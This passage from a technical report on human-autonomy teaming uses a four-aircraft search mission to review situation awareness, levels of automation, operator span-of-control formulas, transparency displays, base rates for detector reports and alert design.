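| Perception | Whether its data are valid; its condition; its tasks and progress; its current goals | Whether its data are valid; how busy the operator is; the operator's tasks and progress; the operator's current goals |
| Comprehension | How the operator's tasks affect the aircraft's; whether the aircraft can do what it has been given | How the aircraft's tasks affect the operator's; whether the operator can do what remains |
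| Projection | Its plans and next actions | The operator's plans and next actions |

Designers can easily overlook the right-hand column. Software that registers four unopened reports on the operator's screen could hold back a routine message about a completed strip. Without that information, it will interrupt when the operator is already busy. The 2019 report also cites experiments by Demir and colleagues (2017) on two ways teammates share information: "pushing" it to someone who will need it and "pulling" it by asking. Pushing mattered more in all-human teams, and teams that included a machine did less of both.

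If the human and the machine both had all the information on both lists, their pictures of the situation would match. The 2019 report calls this "exceedingly unlikely in all but the most trivial of situations" and leaves open how closely the pictures must match. At a minimum, it says, the machine needs some information about its own health and abilities and about the surroundings it shares with the human. If the operator has a model of the aircraft and the aircraft has a model of the operator, each model should contain a model of the other, and so on without end. Any practical system will probably stop after one step.

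*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the two main positions in a disagreement about what team members should have in common. Endsley and Jones hold that each member needs the information for their own role, and that members need a shared picture only where those needs overlap. In the distributed view of Stanton and colleagues, members hold different pictures that need only be compatible, and they pass each other the information the next person can use. Gao and colleagues prefer the distributed view for teams that include AI.

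The two positions have much the same implications for a designer. The operator and the machine need the same information about anything that one of them changes and the other acts on. The operator doesn't need the position of a wing flap, and the aircraft doesn't need the commander's reasons for caring about the village. But if the operator has decided to give up the northern strip and the planning software still lists it as unfinished, the software may pull an aircraft away from the barn to search the strip. In Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, the missing information was the software's automatic mode, which determined what an order to ready the launchers would do.

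Armies already check this kind of agreement between people through the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent before they act (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). A planner could do something similar by showing its interpretation of the goal and boundaries before the aircraft move.

### Four types of automation

Once designers know what decisions a mission involves, they can divide the work. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme with four types of automation, one for each stage in handling information. The 2019 report calls it one of the more successful schemes of its kind. In the four-aircraft case they are:

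- Information acquisition: the aircraft aim their cameras and pick out the frames that contain something of interest.
- Information analysis: the software labels an object "launcher" or calculates when aircraft 3 must leave.
- Decision and action selection: the software recommends, or simply chooses, that aircraft 2 should look at the barn.
- Action implementation: aircraft 2 flies there.

Each of the four types can range from fully manual to fully automatic independently of the others, so the aircraft have no single level of autonomy. A design might automate all of the flying, most of the camera work and some of the analysis, but leave the operator to choose where to send the aircraft.

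Full automation of all four types is sometimes right. The U.S. Air Force's 2015 report gives the example of the F-16's ground-collision system, which takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The system cannot wait for approval from a pilot who has lost consciousness or misjudged a dive. The manoeuvre is also short and its aim is always clear, which is rarely true of identifying a vehicle beside a barn.

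Patterson (2017), whose criticism the 2019 report takes up, thinks the scheme is too simple because it leaves out intuition. People recognise a familiar pattern quickly and with little use of working memory, the small store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. Comparing figures or following rules uses much more of it. On this view, software that gathers and combines information should let the operator understand it at a glance, whereas software that helps with a decision may have to support slow deliberation. Two reports can therefore use very different amounts of the operator's working memory even if the software has processed both in the same way.

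### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who oversee automation are often slow to notice a problem and then slow to work out what it is. Specialists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The 2015 report traces it to interfaces that give little feedback, to people's poor ability to stay vigilant (which can decline after as little as 30 minutes), and to a change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

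In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose driving routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend an answer. They compared five levels of control, from choosing unaided to leaving the choice to the program. When the program failed, people with lower awareness took longer to decide, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. The loss affected people's comprehension but not their perception of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If they are right, a better display can only partly prevent the loss, because operators also need to do something with what they see.

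Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked designs by degree of automation, which rises when software takes over later stages or does more within a stage. At higher degrees, performance in normal conditions clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but awareness declined, and so did performance after the automation failed. The harm was most likely once software moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the four-aircraft case, that is the step from calculating when aircraft 3 must leave to deciding which aircraft should replace it.

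Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected that much of the evidence for this finding came from simplified laboratory tasks. They looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails, which is when they expect the drawback to appear. Their reply is reasonable, but so is the original objection, because trained crews with information-rich displays may stay aware in ways that volunteers in a short experiment do not.

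Automating a decision does not always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people carry out a changing control task with different divisions of labour. Automating the execution of actions helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse after a failure. When software selected among the options, workload was lower and awareness was higher, the opposite of what the later meta-analysis would suggest. People may have had more attention left for watching the task.

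The evidence justifies caution about automating decisions, particularly when the software is unreliable. The 2015 report gives another reason for caution: people combine a machine's advice with their own judgement, so they may take longer to decide, and poor advice makes errors more likely. Systems that criticise a decision after the person has made it have worked much better. In the example, the operator would send aircraft 2 to the barn, and the software would then warn that the aircraft cannot reach the northern strip before dark.

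In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, Couch and Miller (2025) propose a related division of work for identifying aircraft in combat. Software handles the sensors, combines their signals and makes a recommendation under human supervision, while a person takes full part in the final identification. They argue that AI cannot speed up a decision that has a human in the loop, so time has to be saved on the smaller decisions that lead up to it. Their slides, from the Air Force Institute of Technology, present the design without a trial of how well it works.

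### Delegating with the playbook

A fixed division of work between operator and machine may suit one hour of a mission but not the next. The Air Force Research Laboratory's playbook lets the operator choose how much to delegate each time. Its prototype is for defending a base with air, ground and sea vehicles.

Suppose the operator in the four-aircraft case had such an interface. To see the barn more closely, the operator calls an inspection play and marks the place on the map. The software compares the aircraft, suggests aircraft 2, and shows the assumptions behind the plan, such as good visibility and high priority. If cloud is coming in, the operator changes the visibility setting, and the software may propose an aircraft with a more suitable camera. The operator can also try out changes before committing to them, or ask a question aloud, such as the prototype's example, "When can a lethal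 weapon arrive at Gate Delta?" No vehicle moves until the operator consents to the plan. The software then directs the vehicles and tracks progress, and the operator can still revise the play.

This gives the operator an active part in planning, which should help with the problem Endsley and Kiris identified. A 2005 study by Parasuraman and colleagues provides some experimental support for this kind of delegation. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. An interface with plays made teams more successful and faster against an opponent whose tactics they could not predict. However, capture the flag is very different from a military search, and success in the game does not show that players would have noticed a faulty play.

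Choosing how much to delegate also takes work. An operator with several reports waiting will probably give the software as little detail as possible, and so will know least about its plans at the busiest times. The 2015 report describes a similar pattern in airliners, where automation has often reduced the workload in quiet cruising flight and increased it around take-off and landing.

The laboratory has since added ways to start one play automatically when another ends, and to set conditions under which a play begins without further consent. These save time, but an operator who sets a condition at nine o'clock is approving an action at ten based on what was known at nine. This may not matter much for a search pattern, but if the play leads to a report that another unit will use to open fire, the operator needs a chance to reconsider.

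### How many aircraft one operator can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage, and Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to it. The resulting formula is:

Number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs help. Waiting time is any delay before the aircraft gets that help, including the time the operator takes to work out what is happening.

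Suppose each aircraft can be left alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, with no waiting. While one aircraft works unattended, the operator has time to help 120 / 30 = 4 others. That makes five aircraft in total, so four appear manageable with some spare capacity.

However, the operator can't switch instantly from one aircraft to another. After two minutes on other matters, the operator has to recall where aircraft 3 was going, see what has changed and read the new report. If this takes 20 seconds, the calculation becomes 120 / (30 + 20) + 1 = 3.4, so one operator can manage three aircraft but not four.

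If the service assigns the operator four aircraft anyway, each round of attention takes 4 × 50 = 200 seconds, but each aircraft needs help again after 170. If everything is evenly timed, each aircraft waits 30 seconds in every round, and the operator never gets a break. The loss may be small if the aircraft can keep searching while it waits, but it may be decisive if a lorry is about to disappear under trees.

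Real requests do not arrive evenly. The standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer can estimate the effect if the times above are treated as averages around which the actual times vary at random. With three aircraft, a manageable number under the formula, the average request waits about 35 seconds before the operator turns to it. With four, it waits about 62 seconds. The formula's result is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a recommended number of aircraft per operator.

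The inputs can vary as much as the arrivals. In the concept-stage example, each aircraft sends 15 reports an hour and each check takes 90 seconds. This leaves a neglect time of 150 seconds between checks and gives 150 / 90 + 1 = 2.7 aircraft, not counting any time to regain awareness. Neglect time might be several times longer over open fields than over a village, so the same crew could be comfortable at the start of a flight and overloaded by the middle.

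The formula also treats each aircraft as a separate job. But when two aircraft report the same convoy, one check may settle both reports. And when aircraft 2 leaves its route to help aircraft 3, the operator has to think about both at once. The formula also leaves out radio calls from the commander, tiredness and shift changes.

Most seriously, the formula ignores the quality of the operator's decisions. If an operator approves every report in five seconds without regaining awareness, the formula gives 120 / 5 + 1 = 25 aircraft, so worse supervision produces a higher number. Couch and Miller list seven threats to a human's independent judgement in a team with AI: too little time, expertise, awareness or mental capacity, badly calibrated trust, missing controls, and bias. Of these, the formula includes only time and awareness, and it treats awareness only as a delay. Designers should therefore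 measure interaction time on checks that operators have made properly, using the information in the decision table.

### Evidence from exercises and from Ukraine

In a field exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, at US military urban training sites, one person directed a swarm of 100 robots and completed the missions. This seems at first to contradict the estimate, but the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*).

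At 30 seconds per robot, the formula would allow 100 robots only if each could be left alone for about 50 minutes. The commander avoided this problem by giving tactics to groups of robots. A planner who uses the formula should therefore count the things that need separate attention, which may be groups or tasks. Grouping helps only a little in the four-aircraft case. One order can send all four aircraft along their search routes, but the operator must still judge each suspected vehicle individually.

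According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. The article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" recommendations, approving them without being able to examine them.

The weekly total does not show that this is happening. Twelve thousand identifications a week is about 71 an hour around the clock. Checking them all would take 100 working hours a week at 30 seconds each, or 300 hours at 90 seconds. A single operator could not do it, but a modest staff could if the reports came evenly. They probably arrive in bursts during an attack, and the article gives neither the number of people who check them nor the time they spend on each. The warning is plausible, but no one can say how often a check is real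 without measuring both.

Some tasks leave no time for a human check. The same article describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. People control such a weapon mainly through the limits they set beforehand.

Operators usually have more time in a search for vehicles, and their approval should involve more than pressing a button. Madison and colleagues cite the principle that pressing a button in response to a computer's indication, without clarity or awareness, is not acceptable human control. They also expect command systems to become faster and more complex, which will leave operators less time to understand the situation unless designers preserve that time.

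A service that wants one operator for the four aircraft can change any of the times in the formula. Cutting the time to regain awareness from 20 seconds to 10 gives exactly 4, which leaves the operator no spare time. Using aircraft that can safely work alone for 210 seconds gives 5.2, so four would keep the operator busy about 77 percent of the time. If trials show that neither change is possible, the service can either fly three aircraft or add a second operator.

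## Showing the system's state, reasons and uncertainty

The decision table for the vehicle beside the barn lists what the operator needs to know, but not how a screen should present it. One answer is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. In this model, an "agent" is any software or robot that pursues a goal with some independence.

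### The transparency model

Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe the model and the experiments that used it. It has one level of display for each of Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals and plan. This supports the operator's perception.
2. Why: the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. This supports comprehension.
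3. What the agent expects: predicted results, the likelihood of success, and how uncertain these predictions are. This supports projection.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the levels of SAT are independent, so a display can include one without the others. Suppose aircraft 3 breaks off its search to circle the barn. It has fuel for 20 minutes, home is 11 minutes away, and it must land with 3 minutes in reserve, so it can circle for 6 minutes. The messages below are invented.

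| Level | Poor message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | "AC3 MODE 4" | "Aircraft 3 has stopped searching and is circling the barn. Position 2 seconds old." |
| Why | "Replan complete. Optimal route found." | "Suspected military vehicle, half hidden by roof. Aircraft 3 is nearest. Plan assumes no cloud below 600 metres." |
| What it expects | "Fuel 20 min" | "Must leave for home in 6 minutes. Northern strip stays unsearched unless another aircraft takes it. A closer look has settled about 7 in 10 reports like this." |

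All the poor messages are accurate, but "MODE 4" helps only someone who remembers the code, and "Fuel 20 min" leaves the operator to do the subtraction. "Optimal route found" is the worst because it gives the operator no way to check that claim. The better message states an assumption about cloud, which an operator who has just heard the weather forecast can correct.

Chen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a planner that takes three constraints into account. The operator may know from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, and can tell the planner to ignore it. If the planner didn't show its reasons, the operator might never notice that the plan could be better. Their 2018 version of the model therefore adds information flowing from the human to the agent. The screen has to show the reasons the software used, even if a person would have reasoned differently.

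### What the machine must sense about itself

The better messages depend on measurements that many machines do not make. The U.S. Air Force's 2019 report made a system's awareness of its own health and surroundings one of its tenets of trust. For the four aircraft, this awareness mostly concerns the condition of their components, the age of their data and the limits of their testing.

Some components are easy to check. A motor controller, for example, can compare the speed it commanded with the speed it measured. A camera is harder to check because it still delivers a picture when its lens is iced. Software can look for a smudge that stays in the same part of the frame while the ground moves past, or for a picture that is much less sharp than earlier ones of similar terrain.

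An aircraft cannot report that its own data link has failed. The ground station has to detect that messages have stopped, so the aircraft must send them regularly even when nothing is happening. If the aircraft sends one status message a second, the station could warn the operator after three missed messages. The sample requirement at the concept stage allowed ten seconds for identifying the aircraft, so seven would remain.

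Regular messages also help the operator interpret a lack of detections. If aircraft 4 has reported no vehicles for 15 minutes, either the fields are empty or its detector has stopped working, and the map looks the same in both cases. The operator can tell which it is from a message such as "Searching, camera clear, nothing found", provided the software tests the camera before sending the message.

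Operators can mistake old data for new when a link is slow. In the concept-stage example, a small image takes 40 seconds to arrive over the slow link, and a lorry driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in that time. Each item should carry the time when the sensor recorded it, because the arrival time does not show the delay. The display can then draw the lorry's position as a circle that grows as the data ages, without a sharp symbol at the centre, which would send the next aircraft to the wrong place.

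The operating envelope takes the most work. Testers have to record the conditions in which they measured the detector's performance, such as height, light, terrain and camera angle, and the aircraft has to compare them with the conditions in flight. Checking each condition against its own limits is not enough, because the tests may not have covered the combination. Suppose the tests covered heights up to 1,500 metres and a sun as low as 10 degrees above the horizon. An aircraft at 1,400 metres with the sun at 12 degrees is inside both limits, but if the testers flew high only at midday, they have no results for that combination. The software should look for tests close to the current combination of conditions and warn when it finds few.

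It will still miss conditions that nobody thought to record, such as flooded fields that reflect the sky. A separate program can compare each picture with the images used to train the detector and flag those that look different, though it will also flag some harmless ones. The detector's own score is a weak substitute because, like the second Patriot battery in the Hornet case, it is not an independent check. The score usually comes from the same network as the label, so whatever makes the network mistake a tractor for a launcher can also give the wrong label a high score.

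### Experiments with planning software

The best-known support for the model comes from an experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). College students planned missions for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed the basic plan, another added the reasons for it, and the third also showed predictions and their uncertainty.

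In three of every eight missions, the software's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. With the fullest display, participants did best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and they trusted the software more. They took no longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

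This is good evidence for showing a plan's reasons when the operator may have information that the planner lacks. However, all the software's errors were of this kind, and a transparent display is unusually well suited to exposing them because the operator can compare the plan's assumptions with the commander's message. If ice on a camera had corrupted the assumptions, the display would have presented false reasons just as clearly.

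The design also left open whether the predictions or the uncertainty information had helped, because both appeared together. Stowers and colleagues separated them in a replication, which Chen and colleagues summarise. One display showed the plan and the reasons, another added predictions, and the last added uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload did not rise. This time, though, people took significantly longer to respond with the fuller displays, apparently because they were reading them.

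Extra reading time reduces the number of vehicles one person can supervise. If a fuller display increases the time an operator spends on an aircraft at each check from 50 to 60 seconds, the earlier estimate of 3.4 aircraft per operator falls to 120 / 60 + 1 = 3. A service may accept this reduction for better decisions, but it should use the lower number when it sets the crew size.

The model had a smaller benefit for people who worked beside a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They watched a virtual scene for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display, and they used four versions of the display in varying order. They understood the robot's reasoning and foresaw its actions better when the display included predictions than when it showed only the robot's state and reasons. Chen and colleagues report effect sizes (eta squared) of about 0.06, so the difference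 between displays accounted for roughly 6 percent of the variation in scores. People's perception of basic facts and their workload did not change.

In this experiment, displaying uncertainty as a halo around icons added no benefit, and Chen and colleagues concluded that people did not need such nuance for the task. An operator also cannot tell from a halo what to do, but would know to widen the search after reading "Position may be 400 metres out".

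Trust in the robot was highest with the predictions displayed, with an effect size of 0.097, and fell slightly but not significantly when the display showed uncertainty. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a 2017 paper on two studies based on the model, also reports that transparency raised trust only up to a point and that showing uncertainty raised it no further. A good display could produce these results, since showing the machine's uncertainty should sometimes lower trust. Chen and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which people trust an unreliable system more because it has shown that it can identify its own limits.

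### Where more information did harm

Some of the harm comes from the time and effort it takes to read the extra information. In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, people used an automatic classifier to identify targets, and information about the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors helped them classify more targets correctly. But they also decided more slowly and had a higher workload. The gain in accuracy may be worth the extra time and effort in a search for vehicles, but a Patriot crew with ten seconds would not have had the time.

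Extra detail can also bring back overtrust. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In two related experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles under a heavy workload while software called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a further group saw both the reason and the age of the information, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

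When participants knew little about the new route, seeing a reason made them less complacent and better at choosing, without adding to their workload. Those who also saw the age of the information performed about as badly as those who saw no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust in the software than the group that performed better, so choosing a display by reported trust alone would have favoured one of the two worse ones.

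The likely cause is the wording. "1 hour" could mean that someone reported the fog an hour ago, that it will last an hour, or that the convoy will reach it in an hour. Operators still need to know how old information is, but the message should say what the age implies, for example "Fog reported an hour ago. It may have cleared."

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and giving reasons no longer had a clear benefit. The reasons appeared to harm people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency more than they helped anyone else. People may take a reason as proof that someone has already done the checking.

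*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, an Army study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), provides the strongest evidence against showing everything. It tested 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. They handled four tasks at once on a simple simulator: responding to lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. When a workload model predicted that they had too much or too little to do, automation could take over a task or hand it back.

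Each aviator flew four sessions, which combined two displays with two ways of transferring a task. The transparent display showed the automation's state and reasons, while the "opaque" one left them out. In voluntary sessions, the aviator had to agree before the automation took over, and in forced sessions, it did so unasked. The researchers had expected transparency to reduce workload and improve awareness, but it did the reverse:

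| Measure | Result | Effect size (eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher with the transparent display | 0.35 |
| Comprehension and projection | Better with the opaque display | 0.29 |
| Comprehension across transfers | Better when transfers were voluntary | 0.58 |
| Trust | Better matched to the automation when transfers were voluntary; no significant effect of transparency | 0.34 (for type of transfer) |

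These effects look much larger than those for the supply robot, but the analyses differ, so the figures should not be compared directly. The best combination was the opaque display with voluntary transfers. An aviator who agrees to a transfer already knows it is happening, which may be why the extra panel added so little. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on request or in selected phases of flight.

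This advice conflicts with the planning experiments, probably in large part because the tasks differed. The students needed the reasons to judge the plans. The aviators could balance fuel or follow a circle without knowing why the automation had taken over the radio, so reading the explanation took attention away from their work. Experience and panel design may also have contributed. The operator of the four aircraft does both kinds of work in one shift. Reasons help the operator decide about the barn, but explaining how the planner spaced its search lines would only be a distraction.

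Wider reviews suggest that interfaces showing more information can either help or hinder operators. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a 2024 systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir as evidence that well-designed interfaces can improve awareness without raising workload. Vogl and colleagues cite 2024 work by van de Merwe and by Gegoff for the opposite risk, that the effort of scanning another panel may outweigh its benefit. Puscas similarly warns that, in weapons, dashboards explaining an AI system's process add complexity that can weaken human control.

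### When a 90 percent detector is right half the time

A short display can still mislead if it shows the wrong number. Suppose the detector on the four aircraft finds 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of other objects. Its maker might honestly describe it as 90 percent accurate at finding military vehicles. In the search area, 5 percent of the objects it examines are military vehicles, and the rest are things such as tractors, lorries and sheds.

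Out of 2,000 objects, 100 are military vehicles, and the detector reports 90 of them. The other 1,900 are harmless, but it reports 5 percent of these too, which is 95. The operator receives 185 reports, of which 90 are right:

Share of reports that are right = 90 / (90 + 95) = 49 percent

The 90 percent is the share of military vehicles that the detector reports. The operator needs to know how likely a reported object is to be a military vehicle, which depends on how common military vehicles are (the base rate). The table shows how the same detector would perform on 2,000 objects in other places.

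| Military vehicles among the objects | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 | 99 | 15 percent |
| 5 percent | 90 | 95 | 49 percent |
| 20 percent | 360 | 80 | 82 percent |
| 50 percent | 900 | 50 | 95 percent |

The bottom row resembles a trial on a test range, where the organisers park as many military vehicles as civilian ones to get plenty of data on each. An operator who has seen the detector perform so well in a trial may trust it just as much over farmland, where half its reports are false.

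Scores for individual objects have the same weakness. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the objects that score 90 percent are military vehicles. If engineers calibrated the score on the test range with equal numbers of military vehicles and harmless objects, a score of 90 percent there means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a military vehicle. Over the farmland, where harmless objects outnumber military vehicles by 19 to 1, the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a 32 percent chance. This assumes that each type of object looks the same in both places, which is optimistic.

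A poor message for the operator would be "Military vehicle. Confidence 90%." A better one is:

"Suspected military vehicle. In areas like this, about half of these reports are right. Most common mistake: farm lorry. Check the image."

The better message includes the uncertainty in the label, answers the operator's question, and names the mistake to look for. The interface can show the test counts (90 of 185 reports right, 10 of 100 military vehicles missed) when the operator presses a button. The missed vehicles matter when the operator reports that an area is clear. Only about one in 180 of the objects that the detector passed over was a military vehicle (10 of 1,815), but the commander may care a great deal about these misses.

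The message depends on an estimate of the base rate, which may be little more than a guess before a mission. If intelligence staff think that between 1 and 5 percent of the objects are military vehicles, the honest wording is "between 15 and 50 in 100 of these reports are likely to be right". During the flight, the station can add a running count, such as "12 of the last 40 checked reports confirmed". This count is reliable only if operators check the reports carefully, because an operator who approves everything will make every report appear correct.

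A second look can remove most of the false reports. If aircraft 2 photographs all 185 reported objects with an equally good detector whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real vehicles and about 5 of the 95 false ones. About 94 percent of the confirmed reports would then be right, but the two detectors together would miss 19 of the 100 military vehicles. However, if the first detector mistook a covered hay trailer for a launcher, the same software on another aircraft may well make the same mistake. A different angle, a heat camera or the operator's own eyes would be a better check.

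*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes surveys by a US Army laboratory, between December 2023 and September 2024, on soldiers' requirements for confidence. One asked 22 soldiers what percentage of confidence an AI system would have to report before they would act. They answered separately for three targets (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) and for different phases of the process from finding a target to attacking it. A pilot survey of 10 soldiers compared two rules of engagement: "weapons tight", under which troops fire only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free", under which they may fire at anything not identified as friendly.

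The structure of the questions is useful to designers, since a soldier may accept weaker evidence for turning a camera than for opening fire. There were too few respondents for the answers to set a threshold for the Army, and using them would also be risky until everyone agrees on what the percentage means. A soldier who requires 90 percent probably means that nine out of ten reports should be correct. But if the display shows 90 percent because the detector finds 90 percent of vehicles, every report will appear to meet the requirement even though half of them will be wrong.

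### Alerts and cues other than sight

The same arithmetic explains why operators ignore alarms. Suppose each aircraft checks 50 components once a minute, and each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. The four aircraft make 12,000 checks an hour and produce 12 false alarms, or one every five minutes. If a real fault occurs once in ten hours, the operator will hear about 120 false alarms for each real one.

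Engineers can require two failed checks in a row before the alarm sounds. If the errors are unrelated, false alarms then fall to about one every 80 hours, but real alarms sound a minute later. That delay is acceptable for a camera heater but too long for an engine. Glare that lasts two minutes would still make both checks fail and set off a false alarm.

An alert also has to come early enough for the operator to use it. In the earlier four-aircraft estimate, the operator would take almost two minutes on average to reach and handle a queued warning that aircraft 3 must leave. A warning one minute before the deadline would therefore usually come too late, while one three minutes before would leave some margin. An urgent warning can go to the front of the queue, but this delays the others.

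Some researchers have studied ways to direct people's attention instead of adding to the display. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, examined how pilots divide their attention between an onboard combat autopilot and their other duties. The experiment tracked participants' gaze and head movements as they did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres, while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. With a system that helped calibrate their attention, participants performed these tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The rise in trust is welcome only if the autopilot is reliable, because a pilot who looks away to free time for other tasks may notice a fault too late to recover.

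Touch can also direct attention. Wang and colleagues had 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching vehicle, or both. For the drone, the front of the vest also indicated whether the hazard was above or below. The vest used short pulses at single points because, in pilot tests, sweeping vibrations had worked well for one hazard but caused confusion when there were several. Each person completed 18 trials.

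People rated their awareness higher with the vest alone, and with the vest and cameras together, than with the cameras alone. The differences (Hedges' g, the gap in units of standard deviation) were 0.77 and 0.80 respectively, which are conventionally large or nearly so. Their ratings of understanding were significantly higher than with the cameras alone only when they had both. Workload ratings did not change significantly, although a study of this size could easily have missed a small increase.

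However, these ratings measure how aware people felt. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, but the analysis did not use the accuracy of those answers. Wang and colleagues cite an older comparison in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. With the screens off, a participant who received three clear pulses may have felt well informed without knowing whether the objects were drones or birds.

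For the four-aircraft station, a pulse on one of four points could signal which aircraft needs attention while the operator is looking at another aircraft's images. The pulse should not be used to convey what that aircraft has found. Speech could carry more detail, but soldiers in Mezzacappa's surveys were sceptical of voice commands because of the chaos of battle, and the same noise would drown out spoken alerts. The soldiers also wanted the system's status displayed without sensory overload.

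### Clutter, timing and detail on request

The evidence favours a sparse main screen that always shows what each aircraft is doing, whether its data are current and when it next needs a decision. Reasons and predictions should appear when a decision depends on them, as with the report from the barn. The operator can open the remaining information with a button. Some information may take up less room as a picture. The US Army Research Laboratory has reviewed techniques for presenting information visually, including ecological interface design, which shows the limits on a task directly. For example, a shaded area on the map could show where aircraft 3 can fly and still return home, so the operator would not need to read its fuel, distance and wind separately.

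If detail appears only on request, an operator who doesn't suspect a problem won't see it, so a report from outside the operating envelope should trigger a warning automatically. The station could also adjust the amount of detail automatically. After reviewing 100 studies of autonomous ships, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose software that estimates the operator's state and decides what to explain and when. They found that unsafe actions by operators cluster around handovers and emergencies. Operators most need an explanation at these moments and have the least time to read one, so a wrong estimate then could hide the information they need. A fixed rule, such as always showing the reason for a handover in one sentence, is easier to learn and test.

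Display failures usually leave traces in the station's own records before they cause an accident.

| Design choice | How it can fail | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| What is always on the screen | Too much hides the item that matters | Operators take longer to find the aircraft that needs them, or close panels to make room |
| When alerts sound | Too many false alarms | Operators silence alerts within a second or two, without opening them |
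| How early alerts sound | Too little time to act | Operators respond correctly, but after the deadline |
| What waits behind a button | Operators don't know when they need it | They approve false reports without opening the details |
| What appears without a request | The main message lacks something essential | They open the details for nearly every report |
| How the display shows uncertainty | The wording does not affect decisions | They approve reports at the same rate inside and outside the tested conditions |
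| How the display shows the age of data | Old positions look current | They send aircraft to places that the vehicle has already left |

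## Matching the system's reasoning to the operator's

A display that gives reasons helps only if the operator can follow them. Suppose the detector on aircraft 3 reports a launcher because the light and dark patches along the barn roof resemble patterns in its training images. The station can show this accurately, but an operator who recognises launchers by their wheels, tubes and tracks in the mud has nothing to compare those patterns with. Designers can translate the software's reasons into terms the operator uses. They can also build software that works through the problem more like the operator does, which is the aim of cognitive congruence.

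### A common frame

The U.S. Air Force's 2019 report defines congruence as the degree to which the system and the human "possess correspondence in their underlying cognitive representations and processes". Representations are the terms in which each describes the situation, such as the categories "launcher" and "farm lorry". Processes are the steps from that description to a decision, such as ruling out civilian vehicles first. The idea extends the psychological concept of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their own beliefs conflict. When the conflict is between a person and a machine, the report predicts that the person will trust the machine less.

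The report uses signs and frames to explain how people find meaning in what they see. A traffic jam is a sign to a morning commuter that they will be late for work, and to someone driving to a restaurant that they will be late for dinner. They read it differently because each has a different frame, a remembered outline of a typical situation. The upper part of a frame holds what is always true of such situations, and the lower part has slots for the facts of the case. In the four-aircraft example, the upper part might record that the area contains both civilian and military vehicles, and the slots would hold each vehicle's position, type and movement. New facts can also require a change of frame. If someone on the ground fires at aircraft 2, the operator is no longer running a routine search, and software that continues to plan one is using the wrong frame.

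By the report's account, a human and a machine have congruent representations when they act within a common frame, so that both recognise the same context at any given moment. They can then interpret what they detect in three ways:

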